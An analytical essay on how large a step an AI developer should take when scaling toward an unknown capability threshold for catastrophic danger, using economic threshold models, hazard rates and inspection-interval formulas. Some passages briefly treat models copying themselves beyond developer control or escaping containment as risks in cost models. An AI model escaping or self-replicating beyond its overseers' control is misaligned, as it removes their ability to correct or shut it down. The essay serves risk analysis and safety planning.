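# How large a step to take toward an unknown danger threshold in AI scaling

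## The choice of step size and the terms needed to analyze it

Companies that train large AI models make each generation more capable than the last, mostly by using more computation and improving their algorithms and data. They also choose how large each increase will be. This choice affects safety because a model could acquire abilities that might lead to catastrophe, such as guiding an amateur through building a biological weapon, and nobody knows beforehand how capable a model must be to have them.

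Suppose a developer's strongest model shows no dangerous ability, but such an ability may emerge somewhere above the present level of effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms and data. The developer can train its next model with 2, 4 or 10 times as much. Increases of this size are routine. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, puts growth in the training compute of leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles in about five months and grows tenfold in about seventeen, before any gain from algorithms. The tenfold model would be more useful, but the developer would reach it with fewer rounds of testing than if it took smaller steps. Whether the twofold model is safer depends on what happens when a model crosses the danger threshold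 and on what the developer does between models.

### A small numerical example

A developer's *capability level* is how capable its strongest model is, measured on a single scale. In the example used here, the scale counts doublings of effective compute, and the present model is at 0. The *danger threshold*, which is not known in advance, is the capability level at which a catastrophic property appears unless safeguards prevent it. The example places it at 2.5. A *step* is the increase in capability level between one decision or test and the next. The *step size* is the size of that increase, so a twofold increase in effective compute is a step of 1, a fourfold increase is 2, and a tenfold increase is about 3.3.

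With twofold steps, the developer reaches 1, 2 and then 3, crossing the threshold on the third step. The *overshoot*, which is how far beyond the threshold a step ends, is 0.5. Fourfold steps end at 2 and 4, an overshoot of 1.5. A single tenfold step ends at 3.3 and overshoots by 0.8, less than the fourfold steps, because of where the threshold happens to lie. Longer steps overshoot further on average, though not in every case. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within the step, the average overshoot is half the step size.

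The *frontier* is the highest capability level that any developer has reached. If a rival is already at 1.5, this developer's move from 0 to 1 does not change the frontier. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two competing firms on this basis, so that only the leader's level affects the danger, however close behind the other firm is. Competition also creates problems of its own, such as the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several independent actors in effect decides for all of them.

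Since nobody knows where the threshold is, analyses usually use a *hazard rate*, which is the chance of catastrophe in the next small unit of capability or time, given that none has happened yet. This condition means the hazard rate can rise even while nothing goes wrong. Suppose the developer thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie in each of the next ten doublings. The chance of meeting it in the first doubling is 1 in 10. After five uneventful doublings, only five candidates remain, so the chance of meeting it in the next one is 1 in 5. Fudenberg and Koh treat a hazard that comes from developing the technology as equivalent to an unknown threshold, and they note that a constant hazard rate corresponds to an exponentially distributed threshold. Under that distribution, the next unit is exactly as dangerous as the last one was, however much uneventful progress the developer has made.

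If hazards sum to a cumulative hazard *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, which sums to 0.12 and makes the probability about 11 percent.

### Effective compute and the logarithmic scale

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the AI company's first rules for managing catastrophic risk, defines effective compute as roughly the compute that a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques. If a model is trained with twice the compute of its predecessor, using methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result, it has six times the effective compute. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into a single metric, using scaling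 laws, the empirical relationships between those inputs and performance. Both companies used the measure to decide when to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

On a logarithmic scale a multiple is always the same distance. Going from 1 unit of effective compute to 4 adds 3 units, and going from 100 to 400 adds 300, but the logarithm rises by log 4 both times. The reason for using such a scale is empirical. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale and found that estimated capability grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

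*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is the return to compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Their average for *k* is 0.168 (with natural logarithms), so a fourfold increase in compute adds about 0.23 units of capability, whatever the starting level. A twofold increase adds 0.12 and a tenfold increase adds 0.39. They put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 0.56 units above its GPT-4.5, so the developer's three options range from about 20 to 70 percent of that gap. These figures are rough, because the estimates of *k* came from three families of Meta's Llama models and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

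Doubling a distance on a logarithmic scale squares the multiple it represents. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), threefold gains in both compute and algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup", and twice as much progress makes an 81-fold one, not 18-fold.

Effective compute is a less precise measure than it appears, because the value of an algorithm depends on the scale at which it is measured. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM network at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Two analysts who start from different reference algorithms can therefore assign the same new model different amounts of effective compute, which makes "four times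 the last model" ambiguous.

Capability can also rise by more than expected from the increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improvement at two to three times the earlier rate on three measures. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. A developer who chooses how much to increase compute learns only afterwards how much capability has increased.

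Public releases have advanced the frontier by uneven amounts. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, the frontier rose 6.0 points between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and its o1 that December, but only 0.3 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in 2025. A step of 0.3 points is too small for the index to measure reliably, because the 90 percent confidence interval for GPT-5 Pro alone is about 3.6 points wide.

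### Total distance, step size and waiting time

"Going slower" can refer to any of three decisions a developer makes: how far to go in total before stopping, perhaps permanently, how large each step should be, and how long to wait between steps. The pace of development, measured in capability gained per month, depends on both step size and waiting time, which is why people often conflate the two. A developer that halves its steps and still releases a model every six months halves its pace, but if it releases one every three months instead, its pace stays the same.

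The difference matters because some dangers grow with distance and others with time. The usual source for this distinction is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* describes a state risk as one that comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, in the same account, comes from moving to a new condition and generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

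Bostrom's original contrast concerned a single transition, the arrival of machine superintelligence, and the state risks were mostly those of a world still waiting for it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, keeps this frame and compares humanity to a heart patient who must weigh the danger of an operation against the danger of leaving the disease untreated. He grants in a footnote that superintelligence may arrive through a series of incremental advances rather than a single launch. Gan's model adapts the distinction to such a series. *Step hazard* is danger that accrues per unit of capability gained, however fast the developer gains it, because each stronger model has properties nobody yet knows. *State hazard* is danger that accrues per month spent at a given capability level, because a model has more chances to do harm the longer it is in use. Waiting therefore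 exposes the developer to its own latest model, rather than to the older dangers in Bostrom's account.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three decisions differ. Suppose the step hazard is 0.05 per doubling, the state hazard is 0.01 per month at every level, and nobody learns anything along the way.

| Total growth | Step | Months per step | Total months | Step hazard | State hazard | Chance of catastrophe on the way |
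|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16x | 4x | 6 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 27% |
| 16x | 2x | 3 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 27% |
| 16x | 2x | 6 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 36% |
| 16x | 4x | 12 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 36% |
| 4x | 4x | 6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 15% |

Smaller steps at an unchanged pace leave the risk at 27 percent. A slower pace raises it to 36 percent, whether the developer takes twofold steps every six months or fourfold steps once a year. Stopping at a lower level of growth reduces the risk, but even stopping at fourfold growth does not end it, because the model stays in use and the state hazard keeps accruing at 1 percent a month. Gan likewise notes that a pause removes step hazard while it lasts but does not remove state hazard. Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Racing to Ruin* that the danger comes only from developing the technology and never from using it, so in their model a firm that stops is safe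 from then on. Advice about pausing can therefore depend heavily on whether a modeler assumes that use is also dangerous.

The table omits the main benefits of moving slowly and of taking small steps. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a slower developer reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge but spends more months there. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the same trade-off for the arrival of superintelligence, where delay gives researchers time to reduce the step risk while other risks accumulate. The main benefit of small steps is the chance to test a model, find a warning sign and stop. If nobody runs the tests or acts on the results, small steps amount to one large step.

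### What the simplest model assumes

In the simplest version of the developer's problem, capability is measured on a single scale, the danger threshold is a fixed point on that scale, and crossing it is irreversible. None of these assumptions is quite true, and later sections relax each of them.

Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot capture what a model can do, but theirs still predicts benchmark scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 recorded scores. The prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software-engineering benchmark than its overall score would predict, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. Similarly, a model that is strong in coding for its overall score might acquire dangerous cyberattack skills while that score still looked safe.

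Google's framework alone lists several thresholds rather than one, in fields from biosecurity to the automation of AI research, and they may differ in kind. Full automation of AI research could appear abruptly, because a system that does nearly all of a research team's work must still wait for people to do the rest. Once it does all the work, it can improve its successors without that delay, and Google mentions the possibility of "hyperbolic growth" in capabilities. There may still be some warning, since the framework also includes a lower level at which models triple the pace of algorithmic progress.

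Help with biological weapons is more likely to build up gradually. Each model might give an amateur somewhat better instructions than the last, with no single model marking the change from harmless to deadly, so someone has to choose where to set the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes setting the misuse threshold by expected harm, which in effect picks a point along a gradual increase. Overshooting that point slightly would add only slightly to the expected harm, whereas even a slight overshoot of the point at which AI research runs itself could be catastrophic.

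Thresholds can also move, because better safeguards allow a developer to hold a more capable model safely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with a safety threshold that advances at a fixed rate and a hazard that grows as the frontier moves further beyond it. In their model, a developer above the threshold can become safe again by not advancing until the threshold catches up.

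The assumption of no return is the harshest of the three. A *silent crossing*, in which a developer passes the danger threshold without any immediate sign, may leave time to notice and retreat. Anthropic's 2023 policy provided for something close to this. If a model turned out to have passed the next danger level during training, staff were to lock down access to its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and senior officers were to decide whether to delete them. Such a rule helps only if the first model past the threshold does not do its damage immediately.

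## Whether smaller steps lower the risk when crossing is immediately fatal

If the first model past the danger threshold does its damage before anyone can lock it down, a developer that intends to reach a given capability level runs the same total risk whether it gets there in one step or in fifty. The proof is useful mainly because it shows what small steps depend on when they do lower the risk.

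### How a safe step changes the odds

Let *F*(*x*) be the probability, as the developer judges it before starting, that the threshold lies at or below level *x*. Once the developer has reached *x* without a catastrophe, it can rule out every location up to *x*, which leaves a probability of 1 − *F*(*x*) for everything above. The chance of crossing in the next step, of size *s*, is the share of that remainder which the step covers:

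chance of crossing = (*F*(*x* + *s*) − *F*(*x*)) / (1 − *F*(*x*))

The economist Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, calls this kind of learning "affirmative" because a safe step confirms that the new level is safe but doesn't show how close the threshold is. If the developer thought a threshold near 90 was half as likely as one near 70, it still thinks so after reaching 60 safely.

This example uses a scale from 0 to 100 instead of doublings, with the threshold equally likely to lie anywhere on it. A developer at 50 has 50 unexplored units ahead. One step of 10 covers a fifth of them, so it carries a 20 percent risk. With two steps of 5, the first carries a risk of 5/50, or 10 percent, and the second 5/45, or 11.1 percent. The developer faces the second risk only if it survives the first step, which happens 90 percent of the time, so the total risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111, or 20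 percent, the same as for the single step.

### Why dividing a step leaves the total risk unchanged

The same thing happens with any distribution. Write *L*(*x*) for 1 − *F*(*x*), the probability of reaching *x* safely. The chance of surviving a step from *x*₀ to *x*₁ is then *L*(*x*₁)/*L*(*x*₀), and the chance of surviving a series of steps is the product

*L*(*x*₁)/*L*(*x*₀) × *L*(*x*₂)/*L*(*x*₁) × … × *L*(*x*ₙ)/*L*(*x*ₙ₋₁) = *L*(*x*ₙ)/*L*(*x*₀)

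If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100, the probability of surviving ten steps of 1 from 50 to 60 is 49/50 × 48/49 × … × 40/41. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving 40/50, the same as for a single step of 10. In the 2015 working paper *Threatening Thresholds?*, Diekert compared the problem to walking toward a cliff in the dark, where there is no point in splitting a given distance into several steps.

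If crossing the threshold is immediately fatal, gives no warning and allows no repair, the total risk depends on the level reached, not on the number of steps. This rests on several premises, and step size matters when one of them is false.

| Premise | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|
| The harm is the same however far a step overshoots | Shorter steps overshoot less and so do less harm |
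| Nothing between steps reveals how near the threshold is | Shorter steps give a developer more chances to see a warning and stop |
| Nobody can undo a crossing | A developer that notices a small crossing may be able to retreat |
| The threshold stays in one place | Safeguards may improve between steps and raise the threshold |
| A level that has proved safe stays safe | Time spent at each level adds risk, so many steps with long waits can be worse than a few |

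Only the last premise, if false, gives a reason against small steps. *The Economics of Tipping Points* (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024), a review of models from environmental economics, distinguishes a threshold that is merely unknown from one that is random. If the threshold is random, no level is entirely safe, because a level that did no harm last year may do harm this year under worse conditions. Diekert likens this to standing on a windy cliff edge, where a strong enough gust will eventually come. He prefers to assume a fixed threshold, because a steady risk over time makes disaster certain in the end, even if everyone stops advancing. The choice between the two is less clear for an AI developer, because a model in use also carries state hazard.

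A delay between crossing the threshold and catastrophe is not enough to make small steps useful. Diekert considers a case in which collapse comes some time after the crossing, and people learn they have crossed only when the collapse happens. The delay reduces the harm from crossing, so it may change how far they go, but they still gain nothing by dividing the distance into smaller steps. For smaller steps to help, they would need some way to detect the crossing before the collapse.

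### How far to go

With the number of steps out of the picture, the developer still has to choose a destination. Let *V*(*y*) be the value of stopping for good at level *y*, and let a catastrophe be worth zero. From a safe level *x*, the expected value of going to *y* is *V*(*y*) × *L*(*y*)/*L*(*x*). Going slightly further raises *V* but lowers the chance of surviving to enjoy it, and the two effects balance where

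*V*′(*y*)/*V*(*y*) = *f*(*y*)/(1 − *F*(*y*))

Here *f* is the probability density of the threshold, *V*′ is the gain from one more small unit of capability, and the right-hand side is the hazard rate. The developer should continue while the proportional gain from more capability exceeds the hazard rate. For example, if another unit would add 3 percent to the value and the hazard rate is 2 percent per unit, the developer should continue.

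The starting level *x* appears in the expected value only as a constant divisor, so it doesn't affect which destination is best. A developer that set out for 60 and has safely reached 55 has no reason to change its plan, because it already accounted for surviving that far when it chose 60. Extra decision points help only if the developer might learn something unexpected at them.

Where a developer should stop also depends on whose losses it counts. If a catastrophe causes harm *K* in addition to the loss of *V*, the left-hand side becomes *V*′/(*V* + *K*), which is smaller, so the developer should stop earlier. Suppose the threshold is uniformly distributed between capability levels 0 and 100, and value grows with the square root of capability. The developer should stop at 33 if it counts only the loss of its own benefits, and at 11 if it also counts harm to others equal to the value of reaching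 level 100.

The shape of the developer's belief also matters. The next table compares three beliefs that each give even odds that the threshold lies below 50. The uniform belief is the one used so far. The exponential belief has a constant hazard rate of about 1.4 percent per unit. The heavy-tailed belief leaves a substantial chance that the threshold is very far away. Its survival probability is 50/(50 + *x*), so its hazard rate, 1/(50 + *x*), falls as the developer advances.

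| Belief | Risk of the next 10 units, from 0 | From 50 | From 80 | Stopping point if value grows with the square root of level | Stopping point if value is proportional to level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 20% | 50% | 33 | 50 |
| Exponential | 13% | 13% | 13% | 36 | 72 |
| Heavy-tailed | 17% | 9% | 7% | 50 | None |

When value grows slowly, the three beliefs lead to fairly similar choices. When it grows in proportion to capability, a developer with the heavy-tailed belief never has a reason to stop, because its expected value keeps rising slowly even as its chance of survival falls toward zero, reaching 5 percent at level 950.

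Since capability scales are usually logarithmic in compute, a developer might instead expect each unit to add a constant percentage to the value. With an exponential belief, the growth rate and the hazard rate are then the same at every level, so the developer should either go on forever or never start. With a heavy-tailed belief, the hazard rate falls as the level rises, and the stopping rule can mislead. Suppose that each unit adds about 1 percent to the value and the hazard rate at level 0 is 2 percent. The risk of a small step exceeds the gain, so under the rule the developer should stay put. Yet going to level 150 multiplies the value by about 4.5 with a 25 percent chance of survival, so its expected value is 12 percent higher than that of staying. Diekert avoids this problem by assuming that the hazard rate never falls. Without that assumption, an expected value calculation can favor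 accepting a 75 percent chance of catastrophe because of a guess about the far tail, which safe progress at low levels cannot check.

### What an uneventful record implies

Whether a record of safe steps makes the next step safer depends on the belief about where the threshold lies. Under a uniform belief, as in the earlier example of ten doublings, each safe step makes the next one of the same size riskier. Under an exponential belief, the record doesn't change the risk of the next step. Under a heavy-tailed belief, the record does lower the risk, but the risk of the next 10 units only falls from 17 percent at the start to 9 percent at level 50, which is still far from safe.

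The record counts for more if there may be no threshold. Li and colleagues describe a model by the economists Gerlagh and Liski in which the hazard is either zero or some positive rate *λ* per period, and nobody knows which. If *μ*₀ is the initial probability that the danger is real, then after *t* quiet periods it has fallen to

*μ*ₜ = *μ*₀(1 − *λ*)ᵗ / (1 − *μ*₀ + *μ*₀(1 − *λ*)ᵗ)

If a danger has a 50 percent chance of being real, and a real one would strike with 10 percent probability each period, then ten quiet periods lower the probability that it is real to 26 percent. The risk in the next period falls from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. The choice of belief also affects policy. In Gerlagh and Liski's model, the optimal carbon tax can grow more slowly than the economy because people become less worried. Li and colleagues note that it should grow faster under a uniform belief about the threshold.

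Suppose a developer does not know which belief to hold and starts by giving equal weight to the uniform and heavy-tailed beliefs in the table. If it reaches level 80 safely, it should raise the weight on the heavy-tailed belief to 66 percent, because that belief made a safe outcome more likely. Its estimate of the risk in the next 10 units still rises, from 13 percent at the start to 22 percent, because the remaining 34 percent of the weight is on the uniform belief, which now puts the threshold close by. A safe record can therefore move a developer toward the more hopeful belief while also raising its estimate of the risk in the next step.

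### One step or none

Diekert's model develops these calculations into a theory of when to explore. His main example is a freshwater reservoir that refills every year. If users draw the water table down too far, saltwater flows in and spoils the reservoir for good, but nobody knows the level at which this happens. Past experience shows that using *s* per year is safe. Each year a single owner can stay at *s* or increase use by some amount *d*, up to the reservoir's full capacity.

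The owner values water according to a function *u*, which rises with use but at a diminishing rate, and multiplies next year's benefits by a discount factor *β* below 1. Her best plan is worth

*V*(*s*) = max over *d* of { *u*(*s* + *d*) + *β* × *L*(*s* + *d*)/*L*(*s*) × *V*(*s* + *d*) }

The first term is this year's water, which she gets even if the increase is fatal. The second is the value of all later years, which she gets only if the reservoir survives.

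If staying at *s* is best this year, it is best every year, because the owner learns nothing by staying and faces the same problem the next year. So any sensible plan is some number of increases followed by staying put. Diekert proves that one increase is better than two. Both plans reach the same level with the same chance of survival, but the owner who moves at once gets the higher level of use sooner.

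Dividing the increase has one small advantage, which is that it postpones the second half of the danger by a year. Diekert shows that this advantage is always smaller than what the owner loses by waiting, provided that the second half of the increase is worth making at all. For example, suppose the threshold is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100, the value function is a square root and the discount factor is 0.8. Going straight from 0 to 40 is worth 21.5, while going to 20 and then to 40 is worth 20.7. The risk of ruin is 40 percent either way. The same argument rules out three or more steps, and an endless series of ever smaller steps gains nothing because the owner never quite reaches the intended level.

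She therefore tests the unknown and updates her beliefs at most once. This depends on the damage being the same however far she overshoots the threshold.

The size of that one step depends on how much she can already use safely. With the same functions, Diekert's formula for the best step is (*A* − (1 + 2*β*)*s*)/(3*β*), where *A* is the highest level at which the threshold could lie and *s* is the level already known to be safe. With *A* at 100 and *β* at 0.8, an owner with no safe supply increases use by 42 units. An owner with a safe supply of 20 units adds 20, one with 30 adds about 9, and one with more than 38 adds nothing. The step shrinks because an owner with a more valuable safe supply has more to lose and less to gain. The same logic suggests that an AI developer with profitable, safe models should be more cautious than one with little to lose, if both hold the same beliefs about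 the threshold.

The three owners who increase their use end at slightly different levels, 42, 40 and 39, although the simple stopping rule gives a single level. The levels differ because each owner receives this year's water before any collapse, which makes a single large step slightly more attractive. Diekert notes that an owner who can increase use only by a fixed amount each year takes several steps and ends up slightly lower. With a cap of 10 units a year, the owner who starts at 0 would stop at 39 instead of 42. When crossing is immediately fatal, such a cap therefore lowers the total risk only slightly.

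Diekert acknowledges that few real resources follow this pattern of a single increase followed by either collapse or permanent stability. He treats the result as a benchmark and attributes departures from it to other considerations.

### Several users of one reservoir

Diekert finds that several users can coordinate on caution, even though each keeps the extra water it draws and, unlike a single owner, shares the risk with the others. In his model, *N* identical users divide the safe supply equally, and each decides how much more to take. He looks for Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no user would gain by changing only its own.

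If the safe supply is valuable enough, everyone staying at the present level forever is one equilibrium. A user who took more would gain a little water now but risk its share of a permanent supply. If the safe supply is less valuable, the users can agree on a single joint increase and then stop. Their increase is usually too large, but if the reservoir survives, a single owner starting at the new level would also stay there.

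Caution gets harder as the number of users grows. The figures below use Diekert's formulas, again with a threshold distributed uniformly between 0 and 100, a square-root value function and a discount factor of 0.8.

| Number of users | Safe level at which they stop exploring | Where they go from a safe level of 30 | Risk of ruin on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 39 | 13% |
| 5 | 53 | 63 | 46% |
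| 10 | 64 | 92 | 88% |

There is also always an aggressive equilibrium, in which everyone drains the reservoir at once. A user who expects the others to drain it saves nothing by holding back. With ten users and a safe level below 20, this is the only equilibrium.

Diekert argues that the cautious outcome is fairly robust when it exists. In his ten-user example, over a wide range of starting levels, a user who thinks the others are equally likely to be all aggressive or all cautious does better by being cautious. But in a laboratory experiment he cites on a similar game, participants failed to coordinate on caution. Diekert could not tell whether they had been able to talk to one another, which has helped in other experiments.

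The result also depends on favorable assumptions. The users are identical, and the reservoir refills fully each year as long as it survives. When Diekert replaces the reservoir with a mine that runs out, fear of collapse restrains the users only temporarily, and they still extract too fast. His users also gain nothing from having more water than their neighbors, but rival firms may care a great deal about being ahead.

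### Why some cautious policymakers proceed gradually

In other models with unknown thresholds, the best policy is to move gradually, which seems to contradict Diekert. Gradual movement is usually best in these models because the policymaker cannot jump to the chosen level, or does not want to for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, study a manager who pumps from an underground reservoir that slowly refills. If the stock falls below some unknown level, a disaster makes the water unusable. The manager sets the pumping rate, so the stock can only change over time, and each extra unit pumped in a given year brings less benefit than the last. Even a manager who knew there was no danger would therefore draw the stock down gradually.

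This gradual descent does not reduce the risk per unit of distance. In Tsur and Zemel's model, the chance of disaster at any moment is the hazard at the current stock multiplied by how fast the stock is falling. Speed cancels out over the whole descent, so the chance of survival depends only on the starting and lowest levels. Intermediate steps cancel as before, but here there are infinitely many small ones.

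Their manager is cautious about where to stop. Pumping out more water than flows in carries an expected loss equal to the hazard rate multiplied by the benefits that a disaster would end. Because of this loss, there is a range of stock levels at which the best policy is to hold the stock steady. Drawing it down further would be too risky, and letting it recover would give up water without making anything safer, since the present level has already proved safe. In one worked example, this range covers more than 40 percent of the levels from which a manager who knew where the threshold lay would keep drawing down. By analogy, an AI developer that has already gone further than it should have would do best to stop where it is, since retreating gains it nothing, provided that its present level really is safe to hold.

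Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, added an unknown temperature threshold to a standard model of the economy and the climate. The threshold lowered optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C. In the working-paper version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), the peak is 3.3°C without a threshold and between 2.8 and 3.2°C with one, depending on what crossing it triggers. The reduction is largest when crossing triggers a strong feedback that doubles the eventual warming from each doubling of carbon dioxide.

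The policymaker in these simulations treats the threshold as equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest past temperature and 4.27°C. Another half a degree of warming would then have carried a 14 percent risk of crossing it in 2005, when warming stood at about 0.7°C, and would carry a 39 percent risk from 3°C. If the assumed upper limit is 3°C instead, the best policy under the strongest tipping points keeps warming to just above 2.5°C, while with a very high limit the threshold makes almost no difference.

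The recommended policy still leaves a high risk of crossing the threshold. On the same belief, warming of 3.3°C carries about a 73 percent chance of crossing at some point, and even 2.8°C carries about 58 percent. A policymaker can accept such odds only because crossing in this model makes climate change worse without ending the economy. The simulations are therefore little help in deciding how much risk to accept when crossing is fatal.

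The gradual warming in these simulations has several causes. Diekert points out that the economy cannot replace its machinery and power plants quickly, which limits how far policy can move in any one period. The climate also responds slowly to emissions. When Lemoine and Traeger removed that delay, the best policy came closer to Diekert's. Temperature rose, then for most of the next century stayed at the highest level known to be safe. With the delay restored, the policymaker could no longer hold the temperature at a chosen level, and warming peaked only after the concentration of carbon dioxide had begun to fall.

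Diekert identifies one further cause that does concern the threshold itself. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the damage grows with the overshoot.

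## Sizing a step when overshoot and testing both have a cost

If the harm grows with the overshoot, and a developer can notice that it has crossed the threshold and stop, smaller steps reduce the expected damage. Diekert contrasts two economic models that differ in whether harm grows this way. Rob's *Learning and Capacity Expansion under Demand Uncertainty* (1991) studies firms that build capacity for a market whose size they do not know. Building far too much costs more than building too little several times, so expansion is gradual. In a 2004 model by the economists Costello and Karp, a regulator sets pollution quotas without knowing how much it costs firms to cut emissions. Overshooting by a lot does no more harm than overshooting by a little, so the regulator searches only once.

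### When a developer can reverse a crossing

An AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability while testing a model nobody outside the company has used is in a position like that of Rob's firms. It can shelve the model and lose the cost of training and some time, though the model may have done some harm during internal use. These losses are likely to grow with the overshoot, because a more capable model costs more to train and can do more damage before testing is finished.

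A developer can no longer undo crossing the threshold if thieves have stolen the model's weights, if the developer has published them, or if the model has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, because deleting the original would leave the copies in use. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how to regulate a new technology, treats this kind of irreversibility as a risk of learning by scaling up.

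Whether a developer can reverse a crossing may depend on how far it overshoots. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that a more capable model is better able to escape control. If so, a developer could probably shelve a model slightly past the danger threshold but might fail to contain one far past it.

### Balancing the cost of tests against overshoot

A simple formula gives the best step size from the two costs. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of length *L* above the developer's present level, where *L* is a distance and no longer the probability of survival. The developer advances in equal steps of size *s*, tests after each one, and stops at the first test that reveals a crossing. Each test costs *c*, including the cost of delay, and never misses a crossing. Each unit of overshoot does damage *d*.

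The range contains *L*/*s* steps, and the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of them. The developer therefore runs *L*/2*s* + 1/2 tests on average. The average overshoot is half a step, so the expected cost is about

*c*(*L*/2*s* + 1/2) + *ds*/2

Longer steps save on tests but add to the damage. The two effects balance where *cL*/2*s*² = *d*/2, which gives

*s* = √(*cL*/*d*)

Suppose *L* is 100, *c* is 1 and *d* is 4. The best step is then 5, with an expected cost of 20.5. The expected cost rises to 25.5 with a step of 2.5, because of the extra tests, and also with a step of 10, because of the extra damage. Since the best step depends on a square root, a rough estimate of the damage is often good enough. A developer that misjudges *d* by a factor of four chooses a step that is wrong by a factor of two, which raises the expected cost by 24 percent in this example.

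Damage may grow faster than in direct proportion to the overshoot. If it is *q* times the square of the overshoot, the average damage is *qs*²/3, and the best step becomes the cube root of 3*cL*/(4*q*). The table compares the two assumptions, with *q* set to 1.2 so that a step of 5 has the same expected damage under both.

| Step | Cost of tests | Damage if proportional to overshoot | Total | Damage if it grows with the square | Total |
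|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 20.5 | 5 | 25.5 | 2.5 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 8 | 21.0 | 6.4 | 19.4 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 10 | 20.5 | 10 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 20 | 25.5 | 40 | 45.5 |

The best step falls only modestly, from 5 to about 4, but the cost of choosing badly changes much more. With squared damage, a step of 10 costs twice as much as a step of 2.5, so a developer unsure of the right size should err toward a shorter step.

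The formula can also cover crossings that are sometimes irreversible. Suppose each unit of overshoot adds a 0.1 percent chance that the model escapes before the test, and an escape would cost 100,000 times as much as a test. The expected damage from escape alone is then 100 per unit of overshoot. The best step falls from 5 to about 1, and the expected cost rises from 20.5 to just over 100. A loss that is the same for every crossing, however small the overshoot, would not affect the best step, because taking more or fewer steps does not change the chance of crossing, but it could still be a good reason not to scale toward the threshold at all.

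Engineers have long faced the same problem with equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as a standby generator. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter on reliability engineering, weighs the cost of each check against the loss for each hour a failure goes undetected. The best interval between equally spaced checks is approximately √(2*c*₁*μ*/*c*₂), where *c*₁ is the cost of a check, *c*₂ is the hourly loss and *μ* is the average time to failure. If a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, the average distance to it is *L*/2, and substituting this for *μ* gives the formula above.

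Equal steps don't quite minimize the expected cost. The chapter gives a rule for the best unequal intervals. Under a uniform belief, each step should be shorter than the last by the cost of a test divided by the damage per unit, because the threshold becomes more likely to lie in the next unit as the developer advances. In the example, the steps would start at about 6.9 and shrink by 0.25 each time. This lowers the expected cost from 20.5 to 19.4, so a developer loses little by keeping its steps equal.

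### Expensive and unreliable tests

The number of trials a test needs depends partly on how rarely a dangerous model misbehaves. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator that regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model would do harm in 1 trial in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 trials without harm before approving the release. It needs at least 9,204 if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

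If these trials make up most of the cost of a test, a tenfold fall in the rate of harm makes each test ten times as expensive and the best step about three times as long. A danger that is harder to detect then justifies longer steps, which is an uncomfortable result. The developer might prefer to run fewer trials and accept that some tests will miss a crossing.

The best step is shorter when tests can miss a crossing. In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) consider inspections that miss a failure with probability *b*. If an inspection takes no time, their solution multiplies the best interval by √((1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*)). In the illustration, tests that miss half of all crossings would reduce the best step from 5 to 2.9 and raise the expected cost from 20.5 to about 36. This assumes that each test is equally likely to detect a crossing, even if earlier tests missed it. If testers are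 looking for the wrong ability, every test will miss the crossing, and shorter steps will not help.

### Capping the chance of crossing in each step

Many developers would struggle to put a figure on the damage from a catastrophe. They could instead choose the highest chance of crossing they are willing to accept in one step, *p*, and take the longest step that stays within it. If *F*(*x*) is again the probability that the threshold lies at or below *x*, the longest such step satisfies

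*F*(*x* + *s*) = *F*(*x*) + *p*(1 − *F*(*x*))

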